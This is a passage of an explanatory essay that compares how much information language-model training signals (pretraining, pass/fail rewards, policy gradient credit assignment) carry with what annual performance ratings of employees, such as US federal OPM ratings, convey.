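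Their method divides the gradient for each task by the number of successful attempts, while the standard method divides it by the total number of attempts. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, by telling the model only whether it had guessed the right category. Standard reinforcement learning made no real progress even with 1,024 guesses per image. The new method, given enough guesses, learned almost as well as a model trained on the correct labels. Both methods received the same kind of feedback, so the new one did better by learning more from rare successes. Neither method can learn from an image if every guess is wrong.

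Ahmad Beirami disputed the contrast between one bit and thousands of tokens. The amount of information a successful example carries about how to succeed depends on how rare success is, not on the example's length. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a demonstration carries log<sub>2</sub> 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information about what makes an attempt succeed. Its other bits concern phrasing, variable names and other details that can vary between successful attempts. By this count, a demonstration still carries about 900 times as much information about success as a pass/fail verdict, which carries 0.011 bits at that pass rate.

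Hernandez adds that the advantage depends on where the demonstration comes from. An expert who writes one brings in information from outside. If a developer instead gets one by letting the model try until it succeeds, that takes about 1,000 attempts, and the verdicts carry 11 bits in total. Selecting the successful attempt gives the model 10 of those bits in a different form. It can't create more, even though the resulting example has a correction for every token.

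This helps to explain why, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well in practice than policy gradient. The fine-tuning applies a supervised loss to every token, so it should work far better than policy gradient if every token's loss counted as information about the task. But the model generated those tokens itself, and only the verdicts on which attempts succeeded added new information.

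Susan Zhang argued that the limit comes from a design choice. A single pass/fail reward at the end of an episode carries at most one bit, but reinforcement learning doesn't require the reward to take that form. Hernandez's calculation supports her, since the limit rises to *T* bits if each of *T* tokens is marked right or wrong. In his toy example, the hidden answer is a string of random zeros and ones, and marking each digit reveals the whole string.

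A commenter on Patel's essay made a similar point about Go programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to predict who won each game, but at every position it also learned to predict the move probabilities produced by a search through possible continuations, which gave it far more than one bit per game. Go has exact rules that make such a search possible. For the billing program, someone would have to judge whether opening the twelfth file was a good move, and wrong judgments would add noise. Thinking Machines' argument covered only policy gradient methods with a single score per episode, so Zhang's objection limits where their conclusion applies but doesn't contradict it.

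### Preferences and graded scores

Developers also train models on pairwise preferences, where a person or another model picks the better of two responses. The choice carries at most one bit, and less if one response is obviously better or the judge makes mistakes. A judge who ranks four responses chooses among 24 orders, so the ranking can carry up to 4.6 bits.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of *N* fixed candidates conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits about the standard behind the choice. If a developer trains eight versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score, that choice therefore adds at most 3 bits of information. The improvement can still be large, since one bit is enough to choose a perfect candidate over a poor one.

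A graded score can carry more information than a pass/fail reward. If the billing program has ten tests and the reward is the number passed, the reward has eleven possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits. A list of which tests passed could carry up to 10 bits. A graded score also helps when every attempt fails. Under pass/fail scoring, sixteen repairs that each fail at least one test all get a 0, which gives GRPO no differences to learn from. If the reward is the number of tests passed, and some repairs pass nine while others pass only four, GRPO can use the difference to compute a gradient.

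The number of possible scores sets only an upper limit on how much information a score carries. If nearly every attempt passes exactly nine tests, the score is almost as predictable as a verdict of "fail" and carries little information. Ord observes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. If a grader gives one repair 0.7312 and another 0.7315, the gap probably doesn't reflect a real difference between them.

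## How much information does a performance review carry?

A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.32 bits, more than twice the maximum for a pass/fail verdict on a model's work. A rating reaches that limit only if managers give all five ratings equally often and make no errors, and employees have no idea which rating to expect. In practice, a rating probably gives an employee only about half a bit of new information about how well she works.

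### The spread of real ratings

According to the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) report *Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate, and Certain Other Employees* (2026), 42.7% of ordinary federal employees on the five-level scale received a 5 ("Outstanding") in the 2024 fiscal year, and 21.7% received a 4. About 0.5% received less than a 3 ("Fully Successful"), which leaves about 35% with a 3. The entropy of this distribution is 1.57 bits.

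OPM considers these ratings inflated, and nearly two-thirds of employees get a 4 or a 5. But managers spread their ratings fairly evenly over the three levels they use, and 1.57 bits is almost the most that three levels can carry (log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58). The ratings fall 0.75 bits short of the five-level maximum because managers hardly ever use the other two levels. Ratings are more bunched on the four-level scale that some agencies use, where 55% of employees received the top rating and 34% the next one. The entropy there is 1.35 bits out of a possible 2.

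*(Not) Managing Performance* (Kupor, 2025), by OPM's director, reports the agency's own ratings for two years. The share of employees with a 5 fell from 49% to 36%, and the share with a 3 rose from 16% to 27%. This raised the entropy of the ratings from 1.59 bits to 1.69. The ratings of the most senior executives changed much more. In the first year, 63% received a 5 and nobody received less than a 3. In the second, 21% received a 5 and 15% received a 2. Their entropy rose from 1.17 bits to 1.94, though the percentages are consistent with groups of only 19 people in the first year and 33 in the second.

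### Quotas for top ratings

Some employers use a forced distribution, which fixes or limits the share of employees who can receive each rating. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) banned the practice for decades. In 1995 it considered lifting the ban, but critics persuaded it that forced distributions were incompatible with good management. A regulation that took effect in October 2025 lifted the ban for senior executives, and from the 2026 fiscal year no more than 30% of them can receive a rating of 4 or 5.

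Similar changes followed for most other federal employees. *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate* (Kupor, 2026) announced a rule that lifts the ban, abolishes the rating of 2 and stops employees from filing grievances over their ratings. The rule has been in force since August 6, 2026. In September, OPM limited ratings of 4 and 5 to 40% of employees for the 2026 fiscal year. Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026) quotes the agency calling the limit "a ceiling, not a target".

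Such a cap can easily lower the entropy of ratings, even though it is meant to make them more informative. If an agency divides the permitted 40% evenly between 4s and 5s and gives everyone else a 3, the entropy is 1.37 bits, less than the 1.57 bits of the "inflated" ratings. An example in OPM's *Performance Management Officer Manual* (2026) allows 10% of employees a 5 and 20% a 4. If everyone else gets a 3, the entropy is 1.16 bits. The limits apply only to the top two levels (FedManager, *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*), so managers don't have to give low ratings.

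The cap also changes what a 3 means. In the 2024 distribution, a 3 had a surprisal of 1.5 bits and put an employee in roughly the bottom third. If 60% of employees receive a 3, its surprisal falls to 0.74 bits. *NASA FY26 Performance Expectations and Standards* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces a memo in which NASA tells employees that a 3 is the agency's "rigorous baseline of excellence".

Some employees will have even coarser ratings. OPM's *Briefing decks for employees* explain that agencies may put teachers, seasonal workers and certain other groups on a pass/fail system. If 99.5% of them pass, each rating will carry an average of 0.05 bits, which is less than a model gets from each pass/fail test result when it passes 1% of the time.

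Quotas that cover the whole scale do raise the entropy. Giving each of the five ratings to a fifth of staff would yield the full 2.32 bits. The Okaz newspaper article *انتهاء تقييم مديري المدارس للموظفين* (2026) reports that Saudi education departments limit the top rating to 20% of administrative staff and the second to 25%, with the other 55% sharing the three lower ratings. The entropy is 1.44 bits if that 55% all get the middle rating, and 2.31 bits if managers spread them evenly over the three.

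But a quota can raise the entropy without adding any information about performance. Suppose a manager gives all 20 members of a team a 5, learns that only ten can keep it, and draws lots to decide who does. The entropy goes from zero to 1 bit, but the ratings don't show who worked better. Managers under pressure to meet a quota may do something similar. *‘A rushed and complicated system.’ Federal employees say they’re in the dark* (Heckman, 2026) describes managers "playing a numbers game" under the new federal cap. *‘It’s The Price is Right’* (Wagner, 2026) reports a whistleblower's account of a forced distribution at US Citizenship and Immigration Services in 2025, before OPM had lifted the ban.

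At a center of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 167 employees were eligible for a permanent raise that required the highest performance rating. About half of them asked for it, but the center could award only four. A computer picked the recipients at random, according to Federal News Network's *Social Security expands performance award eligibility, as other agencies rein in theirs* (2026). Choosing four people out of about 83 takes about 21 bits of information, and the ratings supplied none of it because all the candidates had the same rating.

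### How much of a rating reflects performance?

Even a well-spread rating contains errors. Two managers who know the same employee often rate her differently, and the correlation between such pairs of ratings is the usual estimate of rating reliability, *r*. The best-known estimate for a single supervisor's rating is 0.52, which Shen (2014) traces to a 1996 analysis by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt that pooled 40 samples with 14,650 people. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) reports that Rothstein obtained similar values, around 0.5, from a database of 9,975 supervisors, each with two raters, in 79 companies.

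To convert reliability into bits, suppose that performance and rating errors both follow bell curves and are independent of each other. Before the review, an observer's uncertainty about an employee's performance has a certain variance. The rating removes a fraction *r* of that variance and leaves 1 − *r*. The entropy of a bell curve changes by half the logarithm of the change in its variance, so the rating carries

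*I* = −½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *r*)

bits about performance. At a reliability of 0.52, this is 0.53 bits. One full bit would take a reliability of 0.75, and two bits would take 0.94.

More recent estimates of reliability are higher. When both raters directly supervise the employee, the average correlation is about 0.65, which gives 0.76 bits. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou, Sackett and colleagues, 2024) found 0.68 for nonmanagerial jobs, or 0.82 bits. It analyzed 132 samples with a method that keeps the largest studies from dominating the average, and it advises against using a single average for all jobs. So 0.53 bits may be too low for the employee in the insurance office.

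The formula also assumes that the manager reports an exact score. If he instead sorts employees into a few levels by that score, some information disappears. The table shows how much remains when the underlying score has a reliability of 0.52.

| Distribution of ratings | Entropy | Information about performance |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, 2024 | 1.57 bits | 0.37 bits |
| 20% get a 5, 20% a 4, 60% a 3 | 1.37 bits | 0.33 bits |
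| 10% get a 5, 20% a 4, 70% a 3 | 1.16 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Equal fifths | 2.32 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Exact score | no fixed limit | 0.53 bits |

Going from the 10-20-70 distribution to equal fifths doubles the entropy but raises the information about performance by only about half. Most of the added entropy comes from the manager's own error. Improving the manager's judgment would help more than changing the distribution. If reliability rose to 0.68, an exact score would carry 0.82 bits, more than the same manager's current ratings could carry under any distribution.

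All these figures rest on the assumption that whatever two raters agree on is performance. But two managers may agree for the wrong reason, such as both favoring the colleague who speaks up in meetings. They may also disagree because one sees good work that the other doesn't, in which case some of their disagreement is real information. *On putting the horse raters and criteria before the cart* (2024) makes the general point that estimates of rating error indicate quality but don't guarantee it.

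### What the employee could have guessed

The employee in the insurance office has an opinion of her own work before she hears about the 3. The rating can still give her new information, because employees' ratings of themselves are only weakly related to their supervisors' ratings of them. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis of 37,752 people in 115 samples, found a correlation of 0.22 between the two, or 0.34 after statistical corrections.

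If we replace *r* with the square of the correlation, the formula gives 0.04 bits, or 0.09 for the corrected figure. So if she and her manager don't share misconceptions, her own opinion reduces the 0.53 bits only to between 0.44 and 0.49. This estimate may understate how well she can predict the rating, since she may believe she deserves a 5 and still know that her manager gives almost everyone a 3.

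Last year's rating can be a better guide. Suppose her performance never changes, and a different manager rates her each year, so that the errors are independent. After *n* ratings she has

½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *n* · *r*/(1 − *r*))

bits of information about her performance. With a reliability of 0.52, the first rating provides 0.53 bits, the second adds 0.30, and the tenth adds only 0.07. If the same manager rates her every year, his errors tend to repeat and each new rating adds even less. At the other extreme, she may have moved to a job so different that her old ratings are no guide to the new one, in which case the next rating carries its full 0.53 bits. An annual rating is therefore most informative just after something has changed, and least informative for someone who has done the same job in the same way for years.

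### Written comments

Most reviews also contain text. A 200-word comment is about 270 tokens. At 3 bits per token, Ord's estimate for ordinary text during pretraining, it carries about 800 bits, or 1,500 times as many as the rating carries about performance. Many of these bits concern the choice of words, as they do in a worked solution that a model learns to imitate. Nobody knows how many concern what the employee should do differently.

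One can estimate how much information a comment carries by asking how many possibilities it rules out. Suppose the employee can think of 16 equally plausible reasons for her rating of 3, and her manager writes that he marked her down for the missed deadline in March. That gives her 4 bits, about eight times as much as the rating. If he writes instead that she is a valued colleague who should continue to develop her skills, she learns almost nothing, because he could have written the same about anyone in the office. Three paragraphs like that would contain hundreds of bits as text, but she would still have 16 possible reasons for her rating.

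A comment can also be specific and accurate but based on the wrong standard. Kupor reports that some OPM employees had objectives that nobody had reviewed for as long as ten years. In some parts of the agency, employees earned a 5 on their objectives while their organization missed its own. Detailed comments on such objectives would have helped employees do more work that no longer mattered.

The rating can carry at most 2.32 bits, so it preserves little of the text. Under OPM's new system, managers write narratives and panels then compare employees across teams. The manual recommends sessions of two to four hours for 25 to 100 employees. That allows between one and ten minutes for each person's year of work, including any argument over difficult cases.

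### Why employers put up with coarse ratings

Economic theory gives employers a reason to want detailed evaluations. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) considers an employer who wants to reward effort but can see only results, which also depend on luck. Holmström showed that any additional signal, however noisy, can improve the contract if it contains information about effort that the other measures lack. Basing pay on a signal without such information only makes the employee's pay riskier. By this reasoning, an employer who compresses a year of observations into a three-level rating discards useful information.

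Holmström assumed that both sides can see the signal and write it into a contract, but no court can check a manager's opinion. If a good rating earns a bonus, the company saves money by giving a bad one. An employee who thinks she worked well may suspect this and put in less effort or leave. Bentley MacLeod, in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (2003), showed that the best contract therefore compresses evaluations more than it would with a verifiable measure, because fine distinctions cause conflict when the two sides disagree about who did well. The correlation of 0.22 suggests that they disagree a great deal, so heavily compressed ratings are roughly what his theory predicts.

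A similar argument supports delay. In *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (2007), William Fuchs studied an employer who privately evaluates the same employee many times. He found that the employer can benefit from withholding all the evaluations until the end. An employee who hears in June that her year is already a success has less reason to work hard in July. If she hears nothing until the end, a single reward or penalty can motivate a long period of work. In the US government, OPM's *Performance management for federal employees* requires agencies to use the same yearly appraisal cycle from October 2026.

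Fuchs writes about motivation and assumes that the employee knows how to do the job well. If she doesn't, and hears nothing until December, she loses a year in which she could have improved. Kupor complains that many federal organizations lack regular check-ins, and says it would be unfair to give a 1 or a 2 to someone nobody had warned. Late feedback is therefore one reason managers avoid the lowest ratings, which makes the ratings less informative.

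Managers also have simpler motives for being generous. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) summarizes a model by Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel in which a supervisor wants to rate accurately but also cares about the person being rated. The more a rating affects that person's pay, the more tempted the supervisor is to raise it. OPM's own bonus policy created such a temptation, because employees rated 3 could not receive an annual bonus. Kupor thinks this helped push ratings up to 4 and 5.

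### Can a language model write a better rating?

A coarse rating might mean the manager didn't see much, or that he saw plenty and reported it badly. Rilke and Sliwka separated the two possibilities with data from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, workers on Amazon's MTurk platform typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten pages of ten images each. Other participants acted as supervisors. Each saw a worker's result on one randomly chosen page, along with the average and spread of everybody's results, and rated the worker from 0 to 100. The rating was supposed to match the percentage of images the worker had got right on all ten pages. The researchers then gave the same information and instructions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model.

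The page a supervisor saw and whether the rating affected the worker's pay together accounted for 27% of the variation in the human ratings and 99% in the model's. Supervisors who knew their rating would determine a bonus gave about 10 points more for the same result, while the model's ratings didn't change. On average, the humans responded to the results quite sensibly, but individual supervisors gave very different ratings to workers with identical pages.

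These figures allow a rough estimate in bits. The model raised its rating by 0.525 points for each extra percentage point on the page, very close to the best statistical prediction. When the page is chosen at random, the slope of that prediction equals the page's reliability as a measure of the whole job, so the page carries about 0.54 bits about the worker's true performance. The model's rating kept nearly all of this, but the supervisors' ratings in this experiment lost most of it. They kept about 0.1 bits, because at most 27% of their variation came from the page, and the page's reliability was only about 0.5.

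A language model would need to be given more pages to get much beyond half a bit, because it can't provide information the page doesn't contain. Few jobs produce pages with a countable number of correct answers. Where there was no such standard, GPT-5-mini's ratings were much like a human manager's. Rilke and Sliwka asked it to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies, and on an ordinary five-point scale it gave about 60% of them the middle rating. When they asked it to give the lowest rating to the worst fifth, it gave that rating to 0.2%. They suspect it learned this reluctance from how people write about managers.

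They also tested whether spreading ratings out makes them more accurate. They had one copy of the model write job applications at five levels of quality and another copy rate them without access to the intended level. Telling the model to divide the applications into fifths hardly changed accuracy. Showing it five applications at once worked better, reducing the average error on the ordinary scale from 0.75 rating points to 0.51.

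## How does the signal reach the parts of the learner that change?

A rating of 3 can't help the employee in the insurance office unless she can tell what she did to earn it and something in her then changes. Feedback has to travel from the result back to the choices that caused it, and from those choices to the internal parts that produced them. Those parts are the parameters in a model and presumably the connections between brain cells in a person.

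Researchers call this problem credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from finite experience, which describes the first link. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) similarly separates credit across time from credit across the layers of a network.

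### Supervised training

For a supervised token, the first link takes no work. The model gave "blue" too little probability after "The sky is", and the loss at that position measures that one prediction. (If the goal is a working program and not accurate prediction, a demonstration still doesn't show which tokens mattered.)

The training program works out the second link by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule. If a small increase in one parameter raises the output of a unit inside the network by three times as much, and an increase in that unit's output raises the log-probability of "blue" by 0.2 times as much, then the parameter affects the log-probability at a rate of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Most parameters affect the network's output along many paths, and the program adds up the effects along all of them. It works backwards from the output so that each layer can reuse the rates already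 calculated for the layer after it.

One backward pass gives such a rate for every parameter. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this with natural selection. Evolution could change a brain only by changing the genes that build it, and gained only a handful of bits per generation.

### The policy gradient

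We can't use calculus to trace the result of the billing job back to the parameters in the same way. The model computes probabilities, but a random draw then picks each token, and the tests mark the finished work as a pass or a fail. A tiny change in a parameter usually changes neither the token drawn nor the test result, so there is no slope to follow.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a family of methods he called REINFORCE. They look for a correlation between the network's random choices and the reward, and use backpropagation for everything that led up to those choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version for language models:

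∇*J* ≈ (*R* − *b*) · ∇ log π(*y*),

∇ log π(*y*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ∇ log π(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | prompt and earlier tokens).

Here *J* is the average reward, *R* is the reward for this episode and *b* is the baseline, so *R* − *b* is the advantage. π(*y*) is the probability the model gave the whole episode, and *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is its *t*-th token. ∇ is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. The probability of an episode is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* does this in three lines, which add up the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, multiply the total by the advantage and run backpropagation.

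The second link is as exact here as in supervised training. Backpropagation computes how each parameter affected the probability of each token in the attempt, just as it does for "blue". The figures are exact only for small changes, but training depends on their accuracy. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, tiny numerical differences between the program that generates the attempts and the one that trains on them can make a run collapse, even when they don't visibly change the text.

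The first link is much cruder because the same advantage multiplies every term in the sum. Williams described his episodic method as "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times" and found it especially slow. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that most methods for training language models, including GRPO, still give every token the same signal.

*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact first link, in which each token's credit would be the change it makes in the probability of success. Suppose the model starts the billing job with a 50% chance of passing. Finding the faulty function raises the chance to 80%, and the correct repair raises it to 90%. The unnecessary change to the second function then cuts it to 5%, and the tests fail. The credits would be +0.3 for finding the function, +0.1 for the repair, −0.85 for the unnecessary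 change and −0.05 for whatever came after. These add up to −0.5, the reward of 0 minus the initial 50%. With 0.5 as the baseline, policy gradient instead applies −0.5 to every token, including those of the correct repair.

The more an agent does in one episode, the less information a single score gives about each step. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) mentions agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens on a software task. With only one score for the episode, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score also doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made, since attempts with quite different errors can receive the same number. The survey lists 56 methods for assigning credit published between January 2024 and July 2026, many of which add scores for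 single steps or comparisons with a better-informed model.

Uniform credit can work because the pushes on choices that made no difference cancel out over many episodes. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that raises the expected reward.

### One decisive choice among 1,024

A small example shows how long this cancellation takes. Suppose an episode consists of *T* independent yes/no choices, each at even odds. Only one of these choices affects the reward, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With a baseline of 0.5, equal to the pass rate, the advantage is always +0.5 or −0.5.

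Each choice has one parameter, the log-odds of "yes", which starts at zero. At that value, the slope of the output's log-probability is +0.5 when the model outputs "yes" and −0.5 when it outputs "no". At the decisive choice, the slope and the advantage always have the same sign, so their product is +0.25. At any other choice, their signs are unrelated, so the product is +0.25 or −0.25 at random.

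If the training program pools *n* episodes in one update, the decisive choice moves by 0.25*n*. Each of the others takes a random walk, which typically ends about 0.25√*n* from where it started. Measured as a distance, the combined drift of all the others is about

0.25√(*n*(*T* − 1)),

which equals the movement of the decisive choice when *n* = *T* − 1. The table gives the figures for 1,024 choices. A smaller step size would shrink all the movements in proportion.

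| Episodes | Decisive choice | Each other choice | All others combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 25 |
| 100 | 25 | 2.5 | 80 |
| 1,023 | 256 | 8 | 256 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 25 | 800 |

After ten episodes, the model passes 92% of the time, because log-odds of 2.5 mean odds of about 12 to 1. But the update has also changed the probabilities of 1,023 choices that had no effect on the reward, typically from 50% to about 69% or 31%. Although this does no harm in the example, a language model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so an accidental change from training on one task can harm performance on another.

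An ideal reasoner who knows that a single "yes" earns the reward could find the decisive choice in log<sub>2</sub> *T* episodes, which is ten here. She gives each choice a ten-digit binary number. In the first episode, she says "yes" to every choice whose first digit is 1, in the second to every choice whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten rewards are then the digits of the decisive choice's number. Even if she has to answer at random, each reward rules out about half of the remaining candidates, and after 17 episodes there is less than a 1% chance that a wrong one is left. Policy gradient needs 1,023 episodes before the useful movement is as large as the drift. By then it has received 1,023 bits, one per episode, although ten would have identified the choice.

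Demonstrations are no better than rewards at these odds. If a demonstrator always says "yes" at the decisive choice and answers the rest at random, supervised training moves the decisive choice by 0.5*n* and each of the others by about 0.5√*n*, the same ratio as with rewards. When success is rare, learning takes fewer demonstrations than rewarded episodes. If the model starts with a 1% chance of saying "yes" at the decisive choice, the signal matches the drift after about 260 demonstrations, compared with about 26,000 episodes when the model is rewarded for its own attempts.

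*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) finds more generally that the variance of the policy gradient grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, which fits the example above. Li and colleagues describe the problem as dilution, meaning that if only *k* of *T* tokens matter, their signal shrinks to *k*/*T* of its size. That is true if the training program spreads a fixed amount of credit over all the tokens. In the example, the decisive choice gets its full update, and the problem is the noise in the updates to the other choices.

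Random drift eventually averages out, but some unearned credit doesn't. Suppose a model greets the user in 75% of the episodes where it says "yes" at the decisive choice and in 25% of the rest. As training raises "yes" from 50% to 100%, greetings rise from 50% to 75%, even though they never affected the reward. More episodes don't remove the greeting, because it is correlated with success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calculates this effect in a toy model with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. At each update, the average level of a trait changes by its covariance with the weight that the update gives to each response.

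### Doesn't a gradient with billions of entries carry more than one bit?

By the data-processing inequality, computing an update from the reward adds no information about what earns the reward. Suppose someone has a copy of the model and of its finished work on the billing program while the tests are still running. She can already compute two complete updates, one for a pass and one for a fail. Each contains billions of numbers, but the test result only determines which of the two is used. With 16 attempts there are at most 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible updates, and the 16 test results select one of them.

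The numbers in the envelopes describe the model, and they don't show which of the two updates would be an improvement.

The gradient also depends on the forty files the model read, which came from outside, but policy gradient can't turn their contents into a consistent push unless the reward varies. Suppose that after reading a certain file the model edits it 90% of the time, and that every episode gets the same advantage of 1. Each edit pushes the log-odds of editing up by 0.1, and each decision not to edit pushes them down by 0.9. On average there are nine edits for every decision not to edit, so the pushes cancel out. The file affects what the model does next, but only differences in reward can show whether that action was good.

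### How much does the exact second link help?

Developers can also train a model without backpropagation. In evolution strategies, a program makes several copies of the model, adds different random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original model's parameters towards those of the copies that scored well. The program doesn't work out which parameters produced which token.

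Evolution strategies work on models with billions of parameters, even though random drift should be far larger than the useful movement, according to the arithmetic of the 1,024 choices. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used 30 copies of the model per update to train models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player does arithmetic on a few given numbers to reach a target. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 10% to 60.5%, while the best GRPO run reached 32.5%.

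*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found a much smaller difference in accuracy with a newer 4-billion-parameter model. On Countdown, accuracy was 75.1% after 100 updates with evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO. But evolution strategies moved the parameters 87 times as far and left only 4% of them practically unchanged, compared with 88% for GRPO. Most of the extra movement behaved like a random walk, and its squared length grew in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of updates.

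The extra movement seems to have had side effects. Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in turn and tested its general knowledge with MMLU, a standard benchmark. The score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. The researchers also measured how much training on one task changed the model's answers on the others, relative to the change on the trained task. On average, this ratio was more than twice as large with evolution strategies, but it varied a lot across three repetitions.

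In the example of the 1,024 choices, too, the model passed 92% of the time while most of its movement was still drift. So a learner can improve its score without an exact second link. The main benefit of an exact link is that it allows a change without altering the rest of the learner.

### The employee's two links

A rating of 3 doesn't show which parts of the employee's year counted, so she or her manager has to guess. The manager can consider only what he saw and still remembers. She knows much more about the year but less about what he values.

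Neither of them can repeat the year. A developer, by contrast, can give a model the same billing job 16 times, so that any difference in reward comes from the attempts themselves or from chance. Zhang explains that measuring the effect of a single action requires restoring the situation just before it, trying an alternative, continuing under the same conditions and comparing the average results. Nobody can do this for the employee's first week of March, and her colleagues' years don't show how hers would have gone if she had acted differently, because they had other claims and other customers.

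Without such a comparison, even a complete written record may not show whether an action helped or hurt, as Zhang proves with a small mathematical example. In an office version, an employee phones angry customers and writes to calm ones, and every claim ends well. Letters might have failed with the angry customers, in which case phoning is better on average. Or phone calls might have annoyed the calm ones, in which case writing is better. If the files don't record the customers' moods, they look the same in both cases.

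Models lose part of their advantage here when they work outside a test environment. A developer can give a model the text of an earlier attempt, but that doesn't undo changes to a website or restore a customer's patience.

The second link differs much more. No outside observer computes which connections in the employee's brain led to the missed deadline, and none could adjust them if they knew. Her brain changes when she learns, but scientists don't fully understand how it assigns credit. *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems* (2021) notes that basic backpropagation needs connections that match in the forward and backward directions, which brains are not known to have. Each connection may instead keep a temporary trace of its recent activity and change when a reward signal arrives. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, no rule that uses only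 such local information has matched backpropagation at the scale of GPT-class models.

A temporary trace is also unlikely to last from March to December, so the rating has to change her behavior through her memory and thoughts. She reads it, decides what it means, and may decide to do something differently, but she then has to follow through herself.

But this indirect route lets her reason about causes. She knows the color of her folders didn't affect her rating. If she did a thousand things that could have mattered and can narrow them to 16, she has settled about six of the ten bits before the review begins. She can then ask her manager which of the 16 he had in mind, or run an experiment, such as tossing a coin to decide whether to phone or write to each new customer. In these respects she resembles the ideal reasoner with the 1,024 choices more than policy gradient does.

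Prior knowledge is a large part of this advantage. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out that people learn simple Atari games in minutes, while older reinforcement learning programs, which started from nothing, needed enormous amounts of play. People already know how to see and act, so they have little left to learn. The essay explains why reinforcement learning works so quickly on a pretrained language model in the same way.

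An employee's reasoning about her rating can also be wrong. If she and her manager mistakenly attribute it to a missed deadline, she may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. Policy gradient avoids this kind of mistake because it doesn't reason about causes. Much of its random error cancels over many episodes, but forty annual ratings are too few for that to happen.

Language models can also reason about causes, but policy gradient doesn't use their conclusions to assign credit. Suppose that during the billing job the model correctly wrote that the second function was fine, then changed it anyway. When the tests fail, the update makes both the correct statement and the mistaken change less likely.

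Outcome rewards therefore resemble performance reviews on the first link but not on the second. Both give one judgment on a long stretch of work without showing which parts earned it. But a manager can only talk to his employee, while a training program can change every parameter according to its part in the attempt. Pope and Belrose's contrast between training and bringing up children is much stronger on the second link than on the first, because after the failed billing job the training program also makes the correct repair less likely, and computes exactly which parameters to change to do so.

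## How do the three compare per update, per hour of work and in total?

Backpropagation can direct an adjustment to the right parameters but can't add information that the feedback lacked, so the table compares the earlier bit counts. The pretraining figures are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and use the settings in DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The outcome rewards are those of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The employee works 2,000 hours a year for forty years and gets one rating a year.

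A ceiling is the most information the feedback could carry, while an estimate accounts for the limit on what the model's parameters can store, or for errors in the manager's ratings.

| | Pretraining | Outcome rewards | Annual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in one update | 94.4 million tokens | 512 verdicts | 1 rating |
| Bits per update | 283 million (ceiling); 9–18 million (estimate) | 512 (ceiling) | 2.3 (ceiling); 0.5–0.8 (estimate) |
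| Bits per hour of work | 840,000 (ceiling); 27,000–55,000 (estimate) | 28 for episodes of 10,000 tokens, 0.28 for a million (ceilings) | 0.001 (ceiling); 0.0003–0.0004 (estimate) |
| Updates in total | at least 350,000 | 10,400 | 40 |
| Bits in total | 99 trillion (ceiling); 3–6 trillion (estimate) | 5.3 million (ceiling) | 93 (ceiling); 3–33 (estimate) |

Outcome rewards bring model training much closer to the management of people in some of these rows than in others.

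### Per update

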